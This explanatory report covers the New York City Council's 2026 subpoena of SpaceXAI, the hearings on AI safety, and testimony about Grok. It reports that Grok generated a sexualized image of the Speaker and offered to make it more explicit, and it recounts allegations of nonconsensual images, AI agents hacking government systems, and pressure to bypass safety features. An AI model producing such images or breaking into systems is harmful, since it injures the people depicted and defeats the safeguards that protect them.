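# The New York City Council's Subpoena of SpaceXAI over Grok

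## Who was involved, and what did the Council demand?

On September 28, 2026, the New York City Council, the city's legislature, subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence business, which makes the chatbot Grok, to testify under oath about AI safety. SpaceXAI sent nobody to the hearing on October 5, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified. The Council then said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and on October 16 a company manager answered questions before the Council's Committee on Technology. Julie Menin, who leads the Council as Speaker, called that testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

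### The Council and its Speaker

The Council's 51 members pass local laws, vote on the city's budget and on land use, and oversee the agencies that the mayor runs. In that oversight role, they mostly question city officials about city services, and much less often question a private company about its product under threat of a court order.

Council members choose one of their own as Speaker, and for the 2026–2029 term they chose Menin, a Manhattan Democrat who joined the Council after the 2021 election. The Speaker has considerable influence over how the Council works. In January, Menin told The New York Editorial Board (2026), in *Julie Menin on Leading the City Council, Working with Mayor Mamdani*, that she had merged the rules committee with the standards and ethics committee and had picked a lawyer to chair it. Members still hold the formal vote, and on January 15 they approved the year's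 committee assignments and Menin's leadership team, according to the New York City Council (2026).

Menin, a lawyer, had used subpoenas before, when she ran the city's consumer protection agency. In the same interview, she recalled that the agency had subpoenaed for-profit colleges, debt collectors and Santander Bank. She said it had always struck her that the Council never did the same to businesses that flouted its laws. An early post on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Political Law's *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities and Issue Subpoenas* (2026), said the Council would be subpoenaing private parties for the first time. Tissera's *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that the subpoena to SpaceXAI was Menin's first as Speaker.

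Most Council hearings are held by committees, each covering one subject. For the October 5 hearing, all 51 members sat as a Committee of the Whole, an arrangement that Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, called rare. The Committee on Technology held the October 16 hearing, and both Menin and the committee's chair, Carmen De La Rosa, took part.

A hearing before the full Council signals that the leadership takes a subject seriously, and it includes every member regardless of committee. Witnesses have the same duty to tell the truth at committee hearings, where they are also sworn in. In the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Oath Administration for Testimony* (2024), Council staff ask three people at a committee hearing to affirm that they will tell the truth and answer members' questions honestly. SpaceXAI therefore did not escape the oath by missing the first date. The change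 meant a smaller hearing mostly about SpaceXAI, instead of one before the whole Council alongside four competitors.

### SpaceXAI and Grok

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, the AI company that Musk started in 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it in February 2026 and went public in June, according to *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), in which the small news site Bot Mutiny summarized reporting by the business channel CNBC. Its best-known product, Grok, is a chatbot that also generates images. Some federal agencies, including the Pentagon, use Grok models. De La Rosa told CNBC that the spread of Musk's technology through the federal government made it more important for the company to answer questions about data privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protection.

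By then, the company was already being sued over Grok's images. *Elon Musk al estrado* (Vazquez, 2026), which draws on the Mexican business magazine Expansión, describes two of the lawsuits. In March, the city of Baltimore sued xAI and X, Musk's social network, alleging that Grok broke consumer protection rules by generating and distributing sexualized images of people without their consent. Separately, a group of teenagers sued xAI in California, alleging that tools connected with Grok had turned real photographs of minors into sexualized images. Both cases are pending, and the Council could ask about safeguards whether or not the allegations were true, but the lawsuits help explain why a city legislature would want to question this company.

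News reports differ on the name of the party that the Council summoned. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) calls it SpaceX, the reports by Tissera and Stan call it SpaceXAI, and Bot Mutiny's calls it SpaceX's AI unit. They also differ on the employer of the witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid. *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety* (Norman-Diamond and Cirrone, 2026) introduced her as SpaceX's senior manager of global government affairs, while BKReader gave her the same post at SpaceXAI.

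The accounts agree more closely about the subpoena itself. Bot Mutiny, following CNBC, and Vazquez both say the Council directed it at Musk by name and at the AI business. However, Vazquez and Stan treat SpaceXAI as the whole merged company, including its rocket business, while Bot Mutiny treats it as one part of SpaceX. The narrower reading probably fits better, since the Council's inquiry was about AI and not about launches. The distinction made little practical difference for the hearing, because one employee could speak for the business under either name. It could have mattered more in court, because a judge asked to enforce a subpoena has to know exactly whom the order binds.

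### How a subpoena differs from an invitation

In mid-September, Menin wrote to the heads of five AI companies, inviting them to appear before the Council. Legislatures usually start with an invitation, which creates no legal duty, so the executives risked only embarrassment if they declined.

In August, officials from the mayor's office skipped a Council oversight hearing on the city's pied-à-terre tax, a tax on second homes, citing pending litigation, according to *NYC council grills absent mayor’s office over pied-à-terre tax rollout* (Formoso, Prussin and Soisson, 2026). They disobeyed no order by staying away, because Menin had issued no subpoena in her first eight months as Speaker, according to City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). Without a subpoena, the Council could do little more than complain and carry on without them.

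A subpoena orders a person or company to appear and testify at a stated time, hand over documents, or both. Because SpaceXAI had been subpoenaed, not merely invited, Menin could call its absence on October 5 a "direct violation".

Witnesses can testify under oath without being subpoenaed. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did so at the October 5 hearing, though Menin had threatened three of the companies with a subpoena before they agreed to come. A subpoena requires a witness to appear. Anyone who then knowingly gives false testimony under oath risks prosecution for perjury, a risk that doesn't apply to a company's blog post about its safety work. Sworn answers also leave a public record, which Council members can later compare with documents or a former employee's account.

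The Council said the October 5 hearing would bring the first public testimony under oath from major AI companies since recent reports of incidents involving their models. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, described those incidents as a string of cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into computer systems, including some that belonged to federal agencies.

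But an oath only requires a witness to be honest, so someone who truthfully answers "I don't know" to every question keeps the oath while telling the Council very little.

Unlike a court, the Council cannot itself punish a witness who ignores its subpoena. Lawyers call its subpoenas nonjudicial because they summon a witness before a body other than a court. If a witness defies one, the Council has to ask a judge for help in the New York State Supreme Court, which, despite its name, is the state's trial court and not its highest court.

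The procedure comes with a small vocabulary:

- A **motion to compel** is the Council's request that the judge order the witness to obey.
- A **motion to quash** is the witness's request that the judge cancel the subpoena or narrow it.
- **Contempt** is disobedience of a court's order, for which a judge can impose a fine or jail.

The order of events matters here. A witness who ignores the Council has defied the Council. Only after a judge has told the witness to comply does further refusal become defiance of a court, and the serious penalties belong to that later stage. The arrangement is slow, but there is a sensible reason for it. The Council decides for itself that it wants somebody's testimony, and it has political motives for wanting it. A judge, who has no stake in the hearing, decides whether the law entitles the Council to get it. (The Council's underlying power to investigate comes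 from section 29 of the City Charter, the city's basic law.)

Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, also warned the company that it could face penalties or other punishment under city laws and regulations if it did not comply. When SpaceXAI did not appear, though, Menin announced that the Council would go to court.

### What the Council asked for

Menin and Ejebe issued the subpoena on September 28 for a hearing seven days later, and it required Musk or another representative of the AI business to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's account of CNBC's reporting. The company could comply by sending a representative of its choice instead of Musk, so headlines about Musk testifying were premature.

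SpaceXAI picked a manager from government affairs, the department that deals with legislators and officials. Someone who works on Grok's safety training could surely have answered more, but the choice looks less unusual given that three of the other four companies also sent people who work on policy. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend, a director of AI policy, and Meta sent Shane Cahill, who directs its AI policy work on legislation. Only Anthropic sent someone whose job is to examine models for dangers. Logan Graham heads its Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's systems could do in the wrong hands. If the Council wanted engineers, it would have had to ask for them, but it reportedly asked only for "Musk or another representative".

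The Council also does not seem to have demanded documents. Bot Mutiny and Vazquez both describe an order to testify, and neither mentions a request for records. This looks like the largest gap in the demand. Test results, incident logs and internal messages about Grok's safeguards would have helped members check the testimony. Without them, members had to rely on what one witness knew and what former employees and other outsiders could tell them. The Council may have had good reasons to leave documents out. A company can dispute a request for records more easily than an order for one person to testify, for example by contesting how much it must search or what it may withhold as a trade secret. A week is also very little time to gather records.

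Although narrow in form, the demand covered a very wide subject. In a letter that CNBC quoted, Menin and Ejebe wrote that they wanted to find out whether AI's "fast-emerging risks" called for "immediate legislative action". They named six areas of concern: privacy, cybersecurity, public safety, the stability of the economy, and harm to consumers and to businesses. Vazquez adds that the Council wanted to know what safeguards the developers of advanced models already use, what further measures might reduce the risks, and what tools the city has for setting new rules.

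Nothing in that list is specific to Grok. The same inquiry covered all five companies, and questioners could ask about almost anything related to AI, from job losses to sexualized images. But a company that receives six headings and no specific questions can say, with some justification, that it could not have known which facts to bring.

The subpoena was meant to help the Council write laws. Members were already considering a package of AI bills, including one that would require outside checks on AI systems and a way for a human to shut them down, and Menin said she wanted the companies' input on the proposals under oath. Vazquez notes that the subpoena did not mean the Council had found SpaceXAI in violation of any of the rules under discussion, which were still only proposals.

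The subpoena differed considerably from Menin's earlier description. In January she had said the targets would be businesses that broke laws the Council had already passed, much like the lenders and colleges she had pursued as a consumer regulator. The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI as a witness with relevant knowledge, for an inquiry into whether the city needed new rules rather than whether the company had broken existing ones.

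## How did the Council get SpaceXAI to appear?

Between September 15 and September 17, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and asked them to take part in a hearing, according to Stan. They had until September 25 to reply. SpaceXAI ignored the letter, and about a month passed before anyone from the company testified.

### What prompted the letters

The Council announced the hearing on September 16, before the last of the letters went out, so the public already knew about the invitation the companies had to answer. Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026) traced the decision to alarming news, including the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On September 14, the day before Menin's first letters, The Guardian covered warnings from Alex Turner, formerly of Google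 DeepMind, and CNN ran a segment with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The Council had last convened a Committee of the Whole in 2022, over the city's response to the arrival of migrants.

By September 28, the Council was giving a second reason for the hearing. Menin cited warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, but also reports that rogue AI agents had hacked or tried to hack government databases, according to The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026). Chen, describing the same break-ins, links to a September 25 New York Times article about OpenAI's AI and US government websites. That article came out more than a week after the invitations, so it can't have been the original reason for the hearing. But it appeared on the day the companies' replies were due, so it may have made Menin less willing to accept a refusal.

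The city's comptroller, who oversees its finances, had also warned of a spike in automated attacks on the systems New York uses for accounting, contracting and payments.

None of the coverage links these incidents to Grok. SpaceXAI could have pointed this out and either declined the invitation or come anyway, but it did not reply.

### A weekend to reconsider

Meta accepted and told the Council that a member of its senior leadership would attend, though the person it sent, its AI policy director for legislation, seems to have been less senior than that. Google and Anthropic declined by the Friday deadline. Hell Gate counts OpenAI among the companies that initially refused, while Stan names only Google and Anthropic. Either way, OpenAI had not agreed, because Menin then authorized subpoenas for all four companies other than Meta.

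She held the subpoenas until 9 a.m. on Monday, September 28, when the Council would start serving them. That left each company a weekend to agree to appear voluntarily.

| Company | By Friday, September 25 | Over the weekend | Monday, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agreed | Already coming | No subpoena |
| Google | Declined | Agreed on Sunday | No subpoena |
| OpenAI | Had not agreed | Agreed on Sunday | No subpoena |
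| Anthropic | Declined | Agreed late on Sunday night | No subpoena |
| SpaceXAI | No reply | No reply | Subpoenaed |

The Council said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their attendance only after it explicitly threatened to subpoena them. The timing supports that account quite well, at least for Google and Anthropic, which refused on Friday and agreed on Sunday. The threat was probably decisive, but the companies also had other reasons to attend. The Council published its package of AI bills that same Friday, and a company facing new rules has an interest in being present when legislators discuss them. Hell Gate also noted that the leaders of the top American AI companies broadly agreed by then that AI should be regulated. That would have made it awkward for their lawyers to tell a judge that the companies shouldn't have to discuss regulation with a legislature.

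Appearing voluntarily also had a practical advantage. A company that expects to testify anyway does better as an invited witness, because a legal order brings worse headlines and leaves less room to change the date or the witness.

By Monday, SpaceXAI had still not agreed to appear, and Menin issued the subpoena. Tissera had reported it by 12:01 p.m., about three hours after the Council had planned to start serving the companies. The Council's press release that day said it might ask the State Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena if SpaceXAI did not comply.

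### The October 5 hearing

SpaceXAI replied to the subpoena sometime in the following week. Chen's article, published at 4 a.m. on the day of the hearing, cites a spokesperson for Menin who said the company had responded but would likely send nobody. A few hours later, Hell Gate wrote that SpaceXAI had ignored the invitation and the threat, and that the Council was exploring its legal options. The two accounts can both be true, since SpaceXAI could have ignored the invitation and the threat but answered the subpoena that followed.

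Neither side seems to have published SpaceXAI's reply. The company may have refused outright, argued that the Council had no power to summon it, or asked for a later date. A company that asks for two more weeks and then testifies eleven days late has behaved very differently from one that refuses and then backs down.

Menin therefore went into the hearing expecting SpaceXAI not to appear. The other four companies testified under oath, and the Council had also lined up Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo, along with city officials responsible for technology, cybersecurity, consumer protection and emergency management. Hell Gate expected the meeting to run into the night, and some Council members told the site they had spent the weekend reading up on AI.

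Menin asked the four companies about their legal liability if an AI model caused deaths or serious financial harm. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC, she concluded from their answers that "no company here, can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best". Coxon testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. Kokotajlo asked the industry to be more open and to develop its leading models more slowly.

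SpaceXAI avoided all of these questions, and its absence may have helped it that day, because its competitors had to explain themselves under oath. The three former insiders had worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so none could describe from experience how SpaceXAI trained Grok. Menin had encouraged current and former employees of all the companies to come forward, on the record or in confidence, but no former SpaceXAI employee testified until the follow-up hearing on October 16.

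Menin responded to SpaceXAI's absence by calling it a "direct violation" of the Council's order and announcing plans to take the company to court. The accusation was her own legal judgment, and no report mentions a judge agreeing with it. A judge's view could have depended partly on SpaceXAI's unpublished reply, since a witness who has formally objected is in a better position than one who just fails to appear.

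### Did the Council file anything in court?

The Council probably did not go to court. On October 5, Menin described court action as a plan. On October 13, when she explained why SpaceXAI had agreed to come, she still described it as something the Council had said it intended to do. News coverage of the dispute mentions no court papers. A petition would normally have been public, and the Council would have had little reason to keep it quiet, since it had been publicizing its other steps against the company.

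The Council also had little time. Because Monday, October 12 was Columbus Day, only four working days fell between the hearing and the announcement that SpaceXAI would testify. Lawyers can draft a petition in that time, but the Council had good reason to prepare carefully. It was trying to enforce a subpoena against a private company for what appears to have been the first time, and a judge who found a flaw in the order would have weakened the next one too.

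After the October 16 hearing, Menin said it had taken a subpoena and a threat of "continued legal action" to make the company appear, according to BKReader. The word "continued" could mean that the Council had already gone to court, but more likely she was counting the subpoena as the start of the legal action. If the Council had sued, she would presumably have said so instead of talking about a threat. News reports can't rule out an unannounced filing, though the court's docket could.

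### The agreement to testify

On Tuesday, October 13, the Council announced that SpaceXAI would testify before the Committee on Technology at 10 a.m. that Friday. In the same statement, Menin said of the earlier hearing, "Conspicuously absent was SpaceXAI, which is unacceptable."

The two sides probably reached their agreement before it was announced on Tuesday, October 13. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) reported the news at 12:52 p.m. British time, or 7:52 a.m. in New York, on the first morning after the holiday weekend. They could have agreed earlier that morning, but Monday or the previous Friday seems more likely. Neither the Council nor the company appears to have said when they agreed.

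No report describes the terms of an agreement either. Any negotiation between the two sides has to be inferred from two differences between what the subpoena ordered and what happened. The date moved back by eleven days, and a committee replaced the full Council.

The Council almost certainly discussed the new date with SpaceXAI, since it had to know that a witness would be there before it announced a hearing about one company. The change gave SpaceXAI eighteen days between the subpoena and its witness's testimony, instead of seven.

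The change of committee is harder to read as a concession SpaceXAI bargained for, because the new format was bad for the company. SpaceXAI avoided appearing before all 51 members, but it got a hearing of its own, with no competitors to share the questions. On the same day, the committee also heard from the former employee and from a British member of Parliament who is in a legal dispute with the company over Grok.

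The Council does not seem to have promised to drop its threat to go to court in return. CNBC's October 13 report did not say whether the Council would withdraw its plan to seek enforcement. Keeping the threat would have been sensible, because SpaceXAI had already missed one hearing and could have missed another.

The legal basis for the second hearing is also uncertain. The subpoena of September 28 ordered testimony on October 5. If nobody extended it to October 16, the company's witness testified under oath that day but came by agreement, not strictly under an order. The Council's summary of the second hearing, in its *Press Releases*, describes a subpoena issued after SpaceXAI missed the October 5 hearing. On a first reading, this could mean that Menin issued a new one for October 16.

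But the same sentence calls it the Council's "first subpoena on record against a private actor". A subpoena issued after October 5 could not have been the first if Menin had already issued one on September 28. Tissera, Stan and The Riverdale Press all reported the September subpoena before the first hearing. The Council most likely got the order of events wrong in its summary.

### Why a manager came instead of Musk

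The subpoena did not require Musk himself to appear, so the company could send someone else. CNBC's October 13 report did not say who would come. Norman-Diamond and Cirrone named Castillo Madrid before 7 a.m. on the day of the hearing. The coverage includes no explanation from the company for choosing her.

Musk's own absence is easy to explain. Menin had written to the heads of all five companies, but none of the four that appeared on October 5 sent its chief executive. She accused only SpaceXAI, which had sent nobody, of a violation. After the company agreed to testify, De La Rosa told CNBC that the Council expected answers from SpaceX. Someone other than Musk could provide them.

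SpaceXAI's reasons for choosing a government-affairs manager are a matter of guesswork. It may have chosen her because her department deals with legislators. It may also have wanted a witness who could disclose less than an engineer. Plaintiffs were already suing it over Grok's images, and they could have tried to use an engineer's sworn account of Grok's safeguards against the company. A cautious lawyer would therefore have preferred a witness who had little to do with building Grok.

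By October, SpaceXAI had missed one hearing and the Council was threatening to sue. Menin and De La Rosa had a second chance to ask for someone else, and could reasonably have insisted on a person who worked on Grok's safety. No report says whether they tried. De La Rosa complained afterwards that the company had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026).

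### Why SpaceXAI changed course

Menin said, both when she announced the agreement and after the hearing, that the prospect of facing a judge forced the company to appear. SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment before the hearing, and the coverage contains no explanation from the company. Council members could have asked Castillo Madrid, who was under oath on October 16, why nobody came on October 5, but BKReader's account of the hearing includes no such exchange.

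The evidence for Menin's explanation is therefore her own word and the order of events, which supports her. SpaceXAI did not respond to an invitation or to the threat of a subpoena, and it did not obey the subpoena itself. It changed its position only after she promised to go to court.

This is also why the mistake in the Council's summary matters. SpaceXAI had already received the subpoena when it skipped the hearing, but the summary puts the subpoena after the absence, as though it had been enough to make the company appear. The subpoena was probably useful mainly because the Council could take it to a judge, who could have done nothing about an ignored invitation.

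A difficulty with the Council's account is that the Council had already raised the prospect of a judge in its press release a week before October 5, and SpaceXAI had stayed away regardless. On October 5, Menin went from saying the Council might go to court to saying that it would.

Menin's public promise to sue could have been enough to get SpaceXAI to appear. The company had some reason to discount her earlier warning about enforcement, since such warnings are standard in legal demands and she had not issued any subpoenas in her first eight months as Speaker. But after October 5 she accused the company of a violation and promised a lawsuit, and CNBC reported both. She could hardly have dropped the matter after that without encouraging future witnesses to ignore her.

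The company may also have wanted more time. A week is short notice for sworn testimony on six broad subjects, and SpaceXAI did answer the subpoena before the hearing. If it asked for a later date in that answer, it was already willing to appear, and the court threat did little more than speed up its appearance on October 16. But asking for a postponement would have been an easy defense against Menin's accusation, and there is no sign that the company ever used it. The reply has not been published, so this explanation remains possible but has little support.

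SpaceXAI may also have appeared to avoid embarrassment. All four of its competitors had testified, and its parent had gone public only in June, so shareholders now had a reason to care about a quarrel with the legislature of the country's largest city. There's no direct evidence for this explanation either, and the same motive would have applied on October 5, when everyone already knew that the other four were coming.

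The company was willing to litigate elsewhere, so a general fear of courts doesn't explain much about why it agreed to appear. In the same month, xAI was asking the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to pause an NAACP lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's computing facilities. It supported the request by telling the court that the American military relied on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing conflict, as Bot Mutiny reported on October 13, the day the Council announced the agreement.

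The company probably responded differently because the stakes were different. In the turbine case, it was fighting over the power supply for its computers. In New York, it could avoid a lawsuit by sending one manager to answer questions on a Friday morning. To resist, it would have had to pay lawyers to argue in public that it should not have to discuss AI safety, while other people were suing it over sexualized images. Menin's threat is still the most likely reason SpaceXAI appeared, but the threat did not need to be severe because complying was so easy. If the Council had demanded internal documents or Musk's appearance in person, the company might well have gone to court instead.

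## What did SpaceXAI say about Grok, and why did the Council reject it?

Gabriela Castillo Madrid testified for SpaceXAI by video link on October 16 and told the Committee on Technology that the company was focused on safety. Menin told her that Grok had made a sexualized image of Menin within seconds. Devin Kim, a former engineer at the company, said it gave safety very little attention. Afterwards, Menin called the company's testimony unacceptable and "not credible", according to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026), a Spanish-language report from the news agency EFE.

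### What Castillo Madrid told the committee

News coverage quotes only a few words of Castillo Madrid's testimony, but several full sentences from Menin. The reports are short, and some of the detail comes from the Council's own news release, which The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) quotes. Castillo Madrid may have given longer answers that no reporter used, which matters because the complaint is that she didn't answer.

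Castillo Madrid defended Grok's safeguards in general terms. Menin asked her how Grok could have made the image despite its "strict controls", a phrase that presumably came from the company. Castillo Madrid said her safety team "could look into that specific instance". BKReader reported that she did not directly address the images.

Members also asked her about Kim, who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. She testified that she knew nothing about his dismissal or his allegations.

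The coverage reports no answer from her about how many people work on Grok's safety or how SpaceXAI tests a model before releasing it, and it doesn't show whether anyone asked. On October 5, Menin had pressed the other four companies to commit, under oath, to holding back any model that failed an internal or external safety evaluation. That would have been a good question for SpaceXAI too, because even a government-affairs manager who can't explain how an evaluation works can find out beforehand whether her company would delay a release over a bad result.

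The reports also do not mention any promise to send figures or documents later. The company came closest when it offered to look into Menin's image, but it set no deadline and did not commit to telling the Council what it found.

### The image of Menin

According to BKReader, Menin demonstrated Grok's behavior during the hearing. But in the Council's news release, she tells the witness that she has created the image, which suggests that she ran the test beforehand and described it at the hearing. Calibre800 reports that Grok also offered her options for making the image more sexualized.

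In January 2026, the company said it had disabled Grok's ability to create sexualized images of real people. Nine months later, Menin used Grok to create a sexualized image of herself. Because the company's claim was absolute, one successful attempt was enough to disprove it. Either the block had failed, it did not cover the version of Grok she used, or the company and Menin disagree about what counts as sexualized.

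The test is much weaker evidence of how often Grok fails. If Grok refused 95 of every 100 such requests, someone who tried once would still have a 5% chance of getting an image, so a single success can't show that the safeguards usually fail. The reports also leave out the wording of Menin's request, the version of Grok and the number of attempts, although "within seconds" suggests she didn't have to try very hard. People also use "sexualized" to describe anything from a swimsuit to full nudity.

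A better test would have repeated the same few requests with many different faces, from new accounts, and counted the refusals. Council staff could probably have done this in an afternoon with photos of volunteers. Castillo Madrid would then have found it much harder to treat the problem as one instance for her safety team to look into.

SpaceXAI could have objected that Menin had consented to a picture of herself. I don't think this would have helped much. Grok has no obvious way to distinguish Menin from a stranger with her photo, so a safeguard that allowed her request would probably allow the stranger's too.

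The options to go further are more troubling than the image because somebody normally has to design a list of more revealing choices, whereas a filter can miss a request by accident. This isn't conclusive, since chatbots also suggest next steps that nobody planned. SpaceXAI could have clarified whether the options were designed. So far, the only evidence that Grok offered them is Menin's own description.

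Castillo Madrid's reply was reasonable as an answer to why this particular image got through, because even an engineer would have had to check the company's logs to find out. But it left open whether SpaceXAI allows any sexualized images of real people, and what exactly the company changed in January.

### Devin Kim's allegations

Kim joined the company in 2024, when it was still called xAI, and it promoted him to a leadership position within months. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. He told the committee that during his time at the company, only three of its 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training.

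Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, relayed more of Kim's testimony, as reported by the local television station PIX11. Kim said he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss replied that safety work was useless and that AI would kill everyone anyway. He also alleged that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. According to Calibre800, he told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

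Kim had already sued xAI and SpaceX in California in June, accusing them of retaliation and wrongful discharge. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes Kim's allegation that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures he asked for. Kim says Ba then fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded Musk's instructions.

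Kim's claims remain allegations. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, and the only response reported from the hearing came from Castillo Madrid, who said she didn't know about the matter.

His accusations should be taken seriously because he worked on Grok's training. He also made the central ones three months before the Council announced any hearing, so he did not invent them for the hearing. But he has interests of his own, since he is seeking damages and now leads an organization devoted to AI risk.

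I think his outdated knowledge is a bigger limitation. He left in September 2025, before the company brought its image generator to X that December. He can describe how managers talked about safety while he was there, and perhaps what kinds of nudity they would accept, but he can't say from experience which safeguards Grok had in October 2026.

His staffing figure also covers only safety training, which presumably means teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company may have had other people filtering Grok's output or removing images from X, and Castillo Madrid did refer to a safety team. His figure was at least a year old, and SpaceXAI could have responded with a current one, but nobody reported that she gave one.

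### Jess Asato's account

Asato, a British member of Parliament, testified about her legal dispute with SpaceXAI. She alleges that Grok generated explicit images and videos using her likeness without her consent.

It is unclear which day she testified. BKReader mentions her in its report on the October 16 hearing, but the same paragraph also covers the earlier session, so she could have testified at either. Calibre800 lists her among the witnesses on October 5. If Calibre800 is right, she did not appear alongside Castillo Madrid, and SpaceXAI had eleven days to prepare a response to her, though neither outlet reports one.

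Asato's account covers a case that Menin's test doesn't, because Menin made the image of herself on purpose. Asato says she never agreed to the images, which is the harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent. But the reports of her testimony don't include when Grok produced the material. If it dates from before the company's changes in January, it can't show whether those changes worked.

### What was already public about Grok's images

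The company added Grok's image generator to X in December 2025, and by early January users were making sexualized pictures of real people with it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* cites one analysis's estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour. That rate would produce roughly 160,000 in a day, though it was measured during an uproar and may not have lasted.

Outsiders could see the scale of the problem because Grok was posting the images publicly, in replies on its own X profile. They can't count images that users make in private. A company can lower the public count by moving image requests into private use, even if it still generates nearly as many images, so SpaceXAI's own records would be the best evidence of whether its January changes worked.

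The company's position changed quickly that month. It first responded to the criticism with "legacy media lies". X's safety team then put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The company did not treat the product itself as something to fix until it later announced that Grok could no longer make sexualized images of real people.

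By then, several countries had moved to block Grok, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in January. Ground News' *Giant Musk Inflatable in Times Square Targets SpaceX, Grok* reports that the European Commission said it would examine whether the company had "properly assessed and mitigated risks". It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that tracks child sexual abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. That figure explains some of the regulators' alarm, but it covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't measure Grok's contribution.

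Before it sold shares to the public in June, SpaceX also had to tell investors about "investigations and inquiries" in the United States over allegations that its AI products had created nonconsensual explicit images or sexualized content depicting children. *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) reported that the company's filing acknowledged several lawsuits over Grok's image features and that the company said it would defend itself "vigorously". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) puts the company's reserve for possible litigation losses at more than $500 million, without specifying how much relates to images.

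American securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks, including ones that may never materialize, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out. The warnings are therefore not a confession, but they do show that Grok's images were a familiar subject inside the company. Its lawyers had written about them for investors months before Menin asked Castillo Madrid how Grok could have made one.

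Critics had also raised broader concerns about Grok's safety before the share sale. WIRED reported on a letter whose signatories said xAI had fallen behind standard industry practice, for example by not publishing a detailed plan for limiting the use of its models in cyberattacks. They wanted the company to publish a safety and governance plan if it kept developing advanced models. Council members could have asked Castillo Madrid whether such a plan now existed, a question that required no technical knowledge to answer.

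The strongest official accusations came after the hearing, when Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's images on November 23, following investigations in both states. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, reports that the states accuse the company of still allowing child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual images to spread, particularly on X. If the states can prove that, the January changes were not enough, and Menin's image was not an isolated lapse.

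Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, goes further, alleging that the company deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users to a struggling product. He points to its marketing of a "spicy mode" and says weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". This resembles what Kim told the committee about tasteful nudes. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. Both states want damages and stronger safeguards on Grok.

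Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) notes that both attorneys general are Democrats. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in their complaints. When they sued, Barmann had seen no update on the California investigation since January.

The company told the Associated Press that child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, had "no place on X or in Grok", and that the same went for explicit images of real people made without consent. It called for the prosecution of people who try to make such material. This policy statement was clearer than anything in the coverage of Castillo Madrid's testimony, and she could presumably have told the Council the same thing in October. But the company, like X's safety team in its January statement, focused on the people who ask for the images and did not explain why Grok makes them.

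### Why the Council objected

Menin had two main complaints. She said Castillo Madrid's safety assurances did not fit the evidence, by which she meant Kim's testimony and the image Grok had made of her. She also said Castillo Madrid avoided the subject of Kim's dismissal, which Menin called "extremely worrying".

The first complaint is partly right. The image contradicts any claim that strict controls prevent such pictures, and it is hard to call a company "focused on safety" when its chatbot offers to make them more sexualized. Kim's evidence about 2025 is less useful for judging a statement about October 2026, because a company can improve in a year.

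Menin went further on the second. She told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was "lying even under oath", according to Kang. The Korea Daily published the article in Korean and English, and it relays an American broadcast, so the wording may not be exact. Menin's remark is an accusation of perjury, so whether it is true depends on what Castillo Madrid knew.

It would be surprising if Castillo Madrid, who handles government relations for SpaceXAI and was about to testify on AI safety, had never heard of Kim. Kim's lawsuit had been public for four months and named SpaceX as a defendant. Reuters covered it in the same week as the company's share sale, which Reuters described as the largest ever planned.

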